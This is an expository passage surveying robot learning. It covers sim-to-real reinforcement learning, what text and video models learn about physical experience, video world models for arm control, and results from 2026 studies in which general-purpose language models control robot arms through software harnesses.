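Trial-and-error practice can damage a robot. Before Javed and colleagues could run their learner for long periods, they had to fix loose screws, worn plastic gears and a broken plastic connector. The joystick then wore out because the robot moved it too abruptly. They switched to metal parts, made the movements smoother and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's power when it draws too much current. After that, the robots completed about 145 hours of learning without anyone intervening.

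Few robots can practise unattended for that long. A joystick returns to the centre and a game restarts on its own, but someone has to pick up a dropped nut. A person had to move the walking A1 whenever it reached the edge of its training area. During Xue and colleagues' block-insertion task, human corrections took up about a quarter of the robot's attempts. The time people spend helping is easy to overlook when counting samples, and in many laboratories it probably limits learning more than computation does.

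A physical robot's first attempts can also be dangerous. A simulated robot can fall 10,000 times without damage, while an untrained physical robot might break itself, damage its surroundings or injure a person's hand. Much of what it learns at this stage, such as not to throw itself onto its head, doesn't depend on exact friction or the wear in a particular gear, so it could learn that in simulation.

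### Simulation first, hardware last

A robot can learn most of a skill in simulation and then correct for the simulator's errors on real hardware. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. After training in simulation, the arm could find and reach for a cube but often failed to lift it, partly because the simulator misrepresented the contact between the cube and the gripper. The car had parked correctly in simulation but often overshot on a real floor.

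Simply continuing to train on the real robot can make it worse. The critic has learned its estimates from simulated physics, and some of them are now too high. The policy shifts towards those overrated actions, which take the robot into situations the critic knows even less about, and the next update is worse still. As and colleagues show that, near the correct estimates, the error this causes in a policy update is at most about

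$$\beta \, c \, q^{M} e.$$

Here $e$ is the critic's error, $q$ is the fraction of that error left after one critic update, and $M$ is the number of critic updates before the policy changes. $\beta$ is the size of each policy update, and $c$ measures how strongly the policy responds to the critic. Suppose each critic update removes a tenth of the error, so $q = 0.9$. Then 90% of the error still affects the policy if it changes after every critic update, but only 12% does if it changes after every twenty.

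As and colleagues therefore updated the policy once for every twenty critic updates and in much smaller steps. Without these changes, none of the three robots improved reliably. Mixing old data with new and gradually phasing out the old also helped, as did letting the robot collect some real experience before changing the policy. With the full method, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including the time a person spent putting things back in place.

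The ten minutes counts only the additional training on hardware, not the training on 512 simulated arms at once. For the four-legged robot, As and colleagues used 8,192 simulated copies with varied physics. A policy trained with only 128 copies did about as well in simulation but was less stable on the real robot, so variety that is easy to simulate can replace some of the practice a real robot would otherwise need.

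The four-legged robot also shows that practice on hardware is an optional refinement for some skills, such as walking on ordinary ground. Policies trained only in simulation can already walk stably, so As and colleagues restricted the speeds the robot practised in simulation to leave something for it to learn on hardware. The arm needed no such restriction, because physical practice corrected a real failure in its grasping.

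The roboticist Kyle Vedder expects simulation to take over more of this work. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he argues that people cannot keep correcting robots by hand on every new task until the robots become reliable, and that reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built to match real situations will prevail. His forecast depends on simulators modeling contact, soft materials and worn parts better than they do now. Where they don't improve, a robot will still need some practice with the real objects, though perhaps only minutes if it has already learned the rest of the task.

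## Physical knowledge and skill from text and recorded video

A robot can learn part of a task from recordings, as it can from simulation, before trying the task itself. Text describes what people see, feel and do, video shows it from the outside, and recordings of robots can also include the commands that produced each movement. A model can train on all of these without moving, so training on them tests how far someone else's experience can replace a learner's own.

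### What text reveals about the senses

To measure the sensory and motor parts of a word's meaning, psychologists ask people how strongly they experience what it refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and through movements of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso. If a program trained only on text can predict these ratings, text must contain that much information about bodily experience.

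Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from nearly 300 Mandarin speakers on all 11 scales. They then predicted the ratings from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word in web pages and news. For each scale, they fitted a simple formula to 90% of the words and tested it on the rest. The rank correlation between predicted and human ratings, which would be 1 if both put the words in the same order, averaged 0.62. It was highest for sight (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39). For "breakfast", the human rating for sight was 3.6 out of 5 and the predicted rating was 3.3, while for taste the human rating was 4.5 and the predicted rating was only 3.0.

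A similar study in English, *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026), found the opposite order. It predicted ratings for about 34,000 words and phrases, with the smallest errors for taste and smell and the largest for sight and hearing. The two studies measured different things. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so a formula that predicts a number near zero for them makes small errors even if it ranks them incorrectly. In the Mandarin data, more than 80% of words scored below 1 for taste. Both results are consistent with a formula that can tell food words from other words but can't rank the many words that hardly involve taste. Averaged over all 11 scales, the English formula's squared error was about 40% lower than that of always guessing the mean.

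These formulas were fitted to human ratings, so people with bodies had to rate most of the words first. A chatbot can rate words without that step, though its training text may have included published ratings. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) gave several GPT models the same instructions as human raters and had them rate 3,611 English words on six senses. The ratings from GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed strongly with people's, but both models tended to link words to too many senses. GPT-4o's ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's, although GPT-4o can also process sound and video.

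In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models and found that the result depends heavily on the question. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, close to the 0.87 expected between two groups of people. Larger models did better. The two small models the researchers examined most closely were weakest on the sensory scales. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which language models matched people less well on the senses and movement than on other aspects of meaning.

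In another task, the researchers asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice", then sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states, social content and word associations. The best model reached only 0.38, compared with 0.97 for people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models produced more word associations than people and fewer feelings. The difference between the two tasks remained when Chlapanis and colleagues compared only the 93 words that appeared in both.

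So when asked directly, the models can report much of what people associate with a word, but they don't draw on it in the same way when they answer freely. Some of this may come from the later training companies use to teach chatbots how to answer, since models without it were moderately closer to people. None of these tests measures skill, and a model may know that breakfast involves the hands without knowing how tightly to hold a full cup.

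### Learning physics by watching

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested what V-JEPA had learned from video of events such as cups being held, dropped and knocked over. V-JEPA predicts a compact description of the hidden part of a clip instead of its exact pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. The same type of model later scored no better than chance after training on video from children's head cameras.

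Like Su and colleagues, the researchers used pairs of videos, a method called *violation of expectation* that comes from research on babies. In one video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the other, it never comes out. At each moment $t$, the model sees $C$ frames of the video $V$ and predicts a description of the next $M$. The researchers call the size of its error "surprise":

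$$S_t = \left\lVert\, p\big(f(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ turns the frames the model has seen into a description, $p$ predicts the description of the coming frames, and $g$ computes the description of the frames that actually follow. The bars stand for the sum of the differences between the two descriptions. The researchers average this surprise over each video, and the model passes if the average is higher for the impossible video. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

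V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects vanish, jump from place to place or change shape. It scored 66% and 62% on two other sets, which also test properties such as gravity and solidity. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the value of $C$ that worked best for each kind of event.

Scores varied widely between kinds of event. On the second set, a smaller V-JEPA model scored 98% on whether objects need support and 75% on gravity, compared with 58% and 55% for untrained networks. It did not reliably beat untrained networks on collisions or on solidity (the principle that objects can't pass through each other). Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons: collisions may be rare in the footage, the model sees only three or four seconds at a time, and perhaps a learner has to handle objects itself to learn how they affect each other. Their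 experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The amount of footage mattered surprisingly little, and the kind of footage mattered more. The researchers trained V-JEPA on a collection of instructional videos that would take about 15 years to watch, and then on smaller samples of it. With only 128 hours, the model still scored above 70% on every kind of event in IntPhys, but it went through those hours about 2,000 times because the researchers kept computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. When trained on slightly more than 128 hours of short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, the model scored close to chance.

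On the newer IntPhys2 test, however, even the model that Su and colleagues tested, which was trained on more than a million hours of video, barely beat guessing. Watching video can teach a model that objects persist, at least in simple scenes, but adding footage alone has not made that knowledge robust.

### From watching to moving an arm

A model trained only on video can predict what will happen next, but not what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left. To add this ability, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the part that describes images and trained a new network to predict how the description would change after a given action, using less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm that people had steered by remote control. The recordings included failures as well as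 successes and had no labels for the task or the outcome. Each action consisted of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening since the last frame.

To use the model, a person gives it a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in its new place. The robot then works as follows:

1. The model turns the photograph and the current camera image into descriptions, $z_g$ and $z_k$.
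2. The planner draws 800 possible actions at random.
3. For each action $a$, the model predicts the description that would follow, $P(a; s_k, z_k)$, where $s_k$ is the gripper's current state, and the planner measures how far this is from the goal:

$$\left\lVert P(a; s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

4. The planner draws new actions similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new image, and planning starts again.

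The researchers tested this on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation on more than a million recorded robot episodes and then on the full collection that the 62 hours came from. Each figure below is an average over 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
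| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a point | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box to a point | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 outperformed Octo with much less robot data, but training on video may not explain the whole difference, because V-JEPA 2 plans each action while Octo imitates demonstrations. People also gave V-JEPA 2 help that isn't counted in the hours of data. They tried several camera positions until one worked, and for the last two tasks they supplied two extra photographs of intermediate steps.

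V-JEPA 2's efficiency depends on whether one counts all its training or only what it needs for each new setting. It was trained on a million hours of video, or 114 years of continuous watching, and needed another 62 hours to learn what the arm's commands did. The ball-moving arm in *DayDreamer* was far more efficient in total, since it learned from eight hours of its own practice and no video. V-JEPA 2 was more efficient if one counts only the extra experience needed to handle a new object in a new room, because it needed none. However, it was much slower in use, taking 16 seconds to plan each action and almost five minutes to move one object, while the *DayDreamer* arm moved 2.5 balls a minute.

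More video brings diminishing returns, at least by one measure. When Assran and colleagues expanded their collection from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by only one percentage point.

### A hundred times more robot data

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept a frozen video model of the same family and expanded the second stage. They trained on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot, and varied the size of the action-predicting network from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Prediction error on unfamiliar scenes fell steadily with the amount of computation $C$ used in training, following

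$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

$A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results, and $E$ is the error that would remain however much computation they used. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two largest models. Those errors were already close to $E$, so Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend more on new and more varied recordings than on larger networks.

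In simulated kitchens, skills appeared in a consistent order as the researchers used more computation, which they measured in arithmetic operations.

| Skill | Computation at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given position | about $10^{20}$ operations |
| Do the same while holding an object | about $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Reach around an obstacle | about $10^{21}$ |
| Push an object towards a target | about $10^{22}$ |

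Pushing needed about a hundred times as much computation as moving the gripper. This fits V-JEPA's trouble with collisions, but it also suggests that V-JEPA may have failed to extract information that its videos contained. The models tested on pushing all learned from the same recordings, so the smaller ones failed because they had not yet extracted the necessary information, not because it was missing. The test was lenient, however, since a push counted as a success if the object moved towards its target at all.

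The two harder skills also depended on a change in training. At first, the models practised predicting only two steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, and on the obstacle task smaller models often beat larger ones. The researchers then had them predict ten steps ahead, which taught them to handle their accumulating errors. After that, larger models were reliably better. The models learned from their own mistakes, much as a robot does when it practises, but their mistakes were in prediction, and recordings were enough to correct them.

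On a physical Franka arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50% and moved one to a new place in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but RoboJEPA was given only a photograph of the final result, with no intermediate steps. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. $\pi_{0.5}$, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, moved an object in 53% of attempts but grasped one in only 5% and never lifted one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. If so, the failure came partly from the written instruction, a problem that a photograph of the goal avoids.

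### Learning a task from one example

Some recent robot models can learn a new task in context from a single demonstration. Generalist's GEN-1.5 needs a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Skild AI's S1 can use a single video of a person doing the task. It scored 66% this way and 9% with only a language prompt. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, from November 2026, is also meant to learn from one example.

The gap between 66% and 9% is a good measure of how much a demonstration can add to a description. The instruction "Open the jar" leaves out where to hold the jar, which way to turn the lid and when to stop, and a short video shows all of this. Each additional task needs only a few seconds of video, but to use it the model must already have learned how to turn what it sees into movements of its own arm, which took a large amount of earlier training.

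A demonstration also can't show what mistakes a particular robot will make. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) built Zeva, a system that learns in context from its own attempts. After each short sequence of movements, Zeva stores a compressed record of what the camera showed, what the robot did and what changed. One memory holds the latest records from the current attempt, and another keeps useful ones from earlier attempts at the same task. When the robot reaches a similar stage, the system retrieves the matching records and adds them to the policy's input, so the policy can take into account that, for example, the gripper slid off a handle last time.

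On five kinds of simulated kitchen task, Zeva succeeded 26% of the time on the first attempt and 73% of the time within four attempts. That looks like rapid learning, but anyone who gets four tries will succeed more often than with one. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, the share of tasks completed within four attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^4 \approx 70\%.$$

The calculation overstates what repetition alone would achieve if some tasks are much harder than others, because a robot without memory would keep failing at the hard ones. Even so, the rise from 26% to 73% is weak evidence of learning by itself. A better measure is how much the memory improves results over the same number of attempts without it. Human demonstrations improved Zeva's results by up to a further 15%, so a person could still show it things it had not learned from its own attempts.

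### What a camera does not record

Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Allen, raised a more basic objection in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies film people doing manual work, hoping that humanoid robots will learn to use their hands from the footage. Brooks argues that this can't work, because human dexterity depends on touch and video doesn't record it. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips fumble at simple tasks such as striking a match, even when they can see what they are doing. Brooks also points out that engineers had good ways to capture sound and images long before machines learned to recognise speech and objects, but have nothing comparable for touch.

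In results from 2026, RoboJEPA grasped and lifted objects with a two-fingered gripper and no sense of touch, so some handling is possible with vision and joint positions alone. But picking up a block doesn't require dexterity in Brooks's sense, such as rolling a screw between the fingertips or noticing that a wet glass has begun to slip.

Other evidence fits his objection better. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works on world models, lists contact and collisions among the things these models still get wrong. It attributes these errors to models learning what usually appears in video instead of the physical laws behind it. Only 6 of the 163 systems in the survey let a user look up the state of objects or their physical properties while the model is running, so a robot that practised in one of the others could see a hand close on an egg but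 could not find out how hard it was squeezing.

This evidence does not settle whether models get contact wrong because they lack touch data. Contact is also brief, often hidden behind the fingers, and sensitive to small errors, any of which might contribute to the models' mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with and without force readings from the same recordings.

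Brooks's argument is also about the limits of cameras. If he is right, somebody has to use a body to gather touch data, but it need not be the learner. A person wearing a glove with pressure sensors could record touch for a robot to learn from, just as remote operators recorded the movements of the Franka arm.

### Borrowed experience

The rest of these models' training data also came from physical experience. People who had eaten breakfast wrote the text that links it with taste. The instructional videos show human hands at work, filmed by people who chose what to show. Most of the robot recordings come from people steering a robot arm or from robots attempting tasks, often unsuccessfully. The models had no bodies of their own during training, but they learned from the experience of people and robots that did. Their success is evidence against the claim that a learner must gather physical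 experience itself, though it can't show that physical knowledge could arise if nobody had a body.

Borrowing recorded experience saves effort mainly because recordings can be copied, whereas a child can't pass on its months of crawling to a younger sibling. Steering the robots for all of RoboJEPA's 6,692 hours would take one person more than three years of full-time work. That is a lot of work to teach one robot to pick up a cup, but any number of later robots can use the same recordings with almost no extra effort.

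It also helps if the recorded body resembles the robot's own. V-JEPA 2 learned what actions do from recordings of the same model of arm that it later controlled. RoboJEPA's physical tests also used that model of arm, which was among the 12 kinds of robot in its training data. Skild's result suggests that a robot can also learn from a human hand, at least for the details of a new task. A robot with a new kind of hand would have far less to learn from. Until somebody had operated it for many hours, it would have to find out for itself what its fingers do.

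## General-purpose models put in control of robots

Researchers can also give a body to a trained model. In an early test in 2023, GPT-4 controlled a simulated A1 robot, but results since September 2026 are much stronger. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted for computer use, programming and professional work. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra's skill at building 3D models on a computer made people wonder whether it could also control a robot. Within weeks, several laboratories had connected it to robot arms.

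### From camera images to a moving arm

The first large test came from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. A *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and turns its answers into actions, connected Astra to the robot. It runs in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, one image from a head camera and one from each wrist, and the measured positions of the grippers and joints.
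2. The model replies with a target position and angle for one or both grippers, and how far to open or close them.
3. Ordinary planning software, with no learned parts, checks that the arm can reach the target and works out the joint movements.
4. The simulated arm moves. The harness then reports how far from the target the gripper ended up and sends new images.

The model gets no depth measurements or list of object positions, so it has to judge from flat images how far to reach. The harness has no ready-made command for picking something up, but it does supply the robot's reach, the height of the table and similar facts, along with a short description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. The planning software also coordinates the joints, a skill the walking A1 had to learn. The tests therefore mainly measure how well the model decides where a hand should go and when it should close.

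### Astra against forty robot-trained policies

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, for 2,100 trials in total, and compared it with the published results of 40 policies trained on robot data. The table gives success rates for Astra, DM0.5 (the best of the 40), and GPT-5.5 (an older OpenAI model that used the same harness).

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
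| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 hardly ever succeeded, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's results. But Astra's lead over DM0.5 depends on the open-ended tasks, in which the robot must work out from words or a picture what to do. Without that category, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. Astra succeeded in 40% of trials at a task that involves solving an equation, while no robot-trained policy ever succeeded at it. But the best robot-trained policy inserted tubes into a rack 59% of the time, and Astra never did. Unlike the other policies, Astra also had the written description of each task.

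Astra succeeded less often when it was shown how to do a task. One demonstration, recorded with the objects in different places, lowered its success rate over 340 matched trials from 22.9% to 17.9%. A demonstration given as a text description lowered it to 12.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that no longer fitted the scene, or that it already understood the task and lacked only the precision to carry it out. GEN-1.5 and Skild S1, by contrast, are designed to learn from a single example.

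Astra shows some signs of learning from the results of its own movements. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it had succeeded in picking up an object and changed the conditions without explanation. When they turned the camera images upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the coordinates, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it noted that it had mixed up forwards and backwards. When they shifted every movement at random by an average of 10 centimetres, it succeeded in three. Eight scenes is a very small sample, and some of the successes may reflect persistence rather than learning. The instructions also gave a hint about the reversed coordinates, because the limits they listed had changed.

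### How much of the weakness was in the harness

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that the harness caused the poor precision results, which might otherwise mean that a model without a body never learns fine control. They improved the harness step by step and tested each version on the same 111 trials, which covered all 42 tasks. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

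| Change, added to those above it | Overall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | 12.7 |
| Keep every image from the current attempt | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds to look again | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Report the grippers' measured position and force | 39.8 | 19.7 |
| Add estimated depth | 42.4 | 20.6 |
| Let the model run code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 29.1 |

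The original harness kept only the last two sets of images, so Astra could forget where it had seen something. Its planning software also occasionally produced a wild swing, which Astra could not see until it was over. Stopping each movement early limited the effect of these swings. With changes to address both problems, Astra's precision score was about the same as DM0.5's had been.

A separate network produced the depth estimates from ordinary camera images alone. They were wrong by tens of centimetres but mostly ranked objects correctly from near to far. In 42 reviewed trials, the number of times a gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16. Once Astra could run code, it used code almost entirely for geometry, such as calculating the position of a hole in a rack from where it appeared in two camera images. A model can learn this mathematics from text, and it substitutes for some of the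 hand-eye coordination that a child acquires by reaching.

Each version of the harness ran only once, so small differences between rows mean little, but the total rise of 20 points is large enough to matter. Some of the apparent lack of physical skill was a lack of information or of chances to look again.

The choice of harness made an even larger difference in another comparison. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, a harness from Apple in which the model writes code that reads the cameras and sends the arm along a whole path. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded 84.7% of the time on a sample of 30 tasks from RoboLab-120, another set of simulated tasks. Astranomy, a harness from Nvidia in which the model chooses one small movement at a time and cannot write code, succeeded 25.3% of the time with the same model on the same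 tasks. Someone who saw only the Astranomy result might have concluded that the model needed practice with a body.

### Other models and other tests

Other general-purpose models can do this too. On the full RoboLab-120 benchmark, AMP1 succeeded 85.6% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5, compared with 51.0% for the best robot-trained policy. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that Astra reached 74.8% in Nvidia's test with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 66.3% when it generated actions directly. The model mattered a great deal as well as the harness, since the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 35.2% of the time with AMP1.

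Bagherieh and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on a physical Franka arm. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, while two robot-trained policies, FLUX 3 Action and $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 49 and 30, respectively. The comparison favoured Opus somewhat, because its harness let it restart the arm after a collision. Without these restarts, it succeeded in 94 trials.

Some of the model's solutions suggest that it can do more than repeat familiar movements. In one trial, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The model slid the plate against the side of the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In another trial, something out of view blocked the arm. The model inferred that it was a shelf and changed its approach.

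Remembering what happened earlier in a task has been hard for robot-trained policies. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026), Astra kept the whole of each attempt in its input and succeeded in 737 of 800 trials (92.1%) on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated memory tasks. People succeeded in 90.5% of trials, and the best robot-trained entry on the leaderboard in 60.8%. The people had an easier interface, since they chose skills from a list and software that knew the positions of all the objects carried them out. Astra therefore did at least as well as people at a harder job, although people moving their own hands would be a tougher comparison.

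Two tasks produced 46 of Astra's 63 failures on RoboMME. In one, it pushed a cube as a demonstration had shown, but declared the task finished without opening the gripper, a step the scoring required. In the other, it had to press a button at the moment a sliding cube reached a target. It touched the button by accident in 12 trials and pressed it too late in 11.

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four general-purpose models through one harness on the same simulated tasks from the RoboColiseum benchmark. Paimon was the top robot-trained policy on the benchmark's leaderboard.

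| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| Paimon | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

Gemini ran with less reasoning than the other models because it responded too slowly at the higher setting, so its lower scores may not be a fair measure of it. All four models scored far below the robot-trained policies on manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and inserting. Huang and colleagues list scores of 63 to 66 points for those policies. None of the four models ever stacked bowls, mostly because they could not grasp the rim. Training on experience recorded from robots still seems to help with manipulation,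 at least with this harness.

### Learning from attempts with fixed weights

In most of these tests, the model started every attempt afresh. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave an early demonstration of what happens when a model can draw on its earlier attempts. He gave Astra a cheap robot arm, brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its five paintings, which Williams reproduces, got steadily better. Any improvement came from in-context learning, with the model's own attempts as the examples.

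Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, tested Astra on a physical robot with two arms. Across twelve tasks, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 36 trials when it had no record of what it had just done, and in 19 when its input included its earlier observations, movements and results from the same attempt. With this record, a model can see that its last grasp was too far to the left, for example, and correct the next one. In trials with small objects (a cable tie, a key and a hex key), Astra never picked up the object without the record, but succeeded in 8 of 9 trials with it.

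Their full system, LEXP, adds a planner and a module that records lessons and when each one applies. It succeeded in 23 of 36 trials. On three of the tasks, Zeng and colleagues removed the stored lessons but kept the planner and immediate feedback, and successes fell from 7 of 9 to 3 of 9. With so few trials, a gap that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the lessons did nothing. The lessons could also come from earlier in the same attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate learning from one attempt to the next.

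In one sequence, Astra did carry a lesson over to later attempts. It was moving bread with tongs and could not see the tips of the tongs. On its first attempt, 333 seconds passed before it made the movement that gave it a better view. On the next two, when it had a stored lesson about inspecting the tips, this took 88 and 83 seconds.

Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1 a folder where the model could keep notes and code between attempts, and tested this version, AMP1+, on RoboDojo with Opus 5.5. The model practised each task in groups of four attempts, with the objects in new places each time. After each group, it learned only which attempts had succeeded, then revised the folder. It could make up to 48 attempts per task but stopped early on 26 of the 42 tasks. On unfamiliar layouts, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1%.

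That figure comes from the most successful of five practice runs per task, so some of the results drew on as many as 240 attempts. In a second experiment, the model attempted each task only once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. Its success rate across all the tasks still rose to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet attempted, had risen from 24% to 47%.

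In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Astra also writes and runs its own code to control a physical arm. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task set-ups. When it had notes and programs saved from four earlier runs, it built a pyramid of blocks in 17.8% less time. The experience recorded in Astra's notes also helped a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which succeeded more often at an assembly task with the notes than without them.

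JustRUA reports a contrary result. Wang and colleagues had an agent watch recordings of Astra's attempts and write new commands and a guide for it, with one practice attempt per task. The score was 37.0 with these additions and 38.0 without them.

| Study | Model | Practice | Without stored experience | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues (three tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | earlier attempts | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
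| Bagherieh and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 48 attempts per task | 26.4% | 84.1% |
| Bagherieh and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | one attempt per task | 26.4% | 57.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | one attempt per task | score of 38.0 | score of 37.0 |

### Why reused experience helped in one study and not another

Wang and colleagues point out that systems with clear gains practise each task many more times than theirs did. A mahjong task, which appears to be the same in both studies, shows why this could matter. The robot has to add a tile to a row. After a demonstration from Wang and colleagues, Astra copied a useful trick, passing the tile from one hand to the other, but then knocked the row over with its final push. It scored zero with or without the demonstration.

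Opus 5.5 practiced for several rounds. From one failure and one success, it worked out that the tile had to be the right way up, which nobody had told it. One round later it learned to open the gripper earlier, and its success rate on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%. When a task can fail at several points, a learner may not discover the second problem until it has solved the first. Imitation learning has the same difficulty with mistakes the expert never made.

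The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because a single pass through the tasks also helped Opus a great deal. Opus may have had more to learn. Its notes covered how the robot's coordinates worked, what the arms could reach, and how to manage without depth measurements or camera calibration. The original RoboDojo harness, on which JustRUA builds, already tells the model much of this, including how the benchmark scores each task, and stored experience helps less when a model has good instructions.

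The studies differed in other ways. Opus could save working code and run it again, whereas Astra could not run code when Wang and colleagues tested reused experience. The studies also used different models, and this kind of learning depends strongly on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 19.8% on RoboDojo after its own practice, but 42.7% with notes that Opus had written. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Wang and colleagues left experience out of their final system partly because practice on the test tasks makes scores hard to compare.

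### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar kind of learning without a robot. The player has to work out the controls and goals of small computer games by trial and error, without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people take, so it measures sample efficiency. Astra scored 99%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

This is strong evidence that a program without a body can learn efficiently by acting, if one counts only its experience in the new game. But the games are easier to learn from than physical tasks such as handling a wet glass, because they wait for each move and the same action in the same situation can have the same result every time. Astra had also learned an enormous amount before it saw the games. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest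 training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors.

### What Astra may have learned from robots

Whether Astra tests learning without a body depends on its training data, about which OpenAI has published little. European law requires a summary of the data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. On the official form, developers give a size range and a general description for each kind of data, which is not detailed enough to show how much a model learned from robots.

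OpenAI had robot recordings it could have used to train Astra. Its data-collection laboratory in San Francisco employed about 100 people in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites a Business Insider investigation from January. There is no public evidence that Astra was trained on these recordings. Researchers who describe it as having no robot-specific training can confirm only that they did not change its weights themselves.

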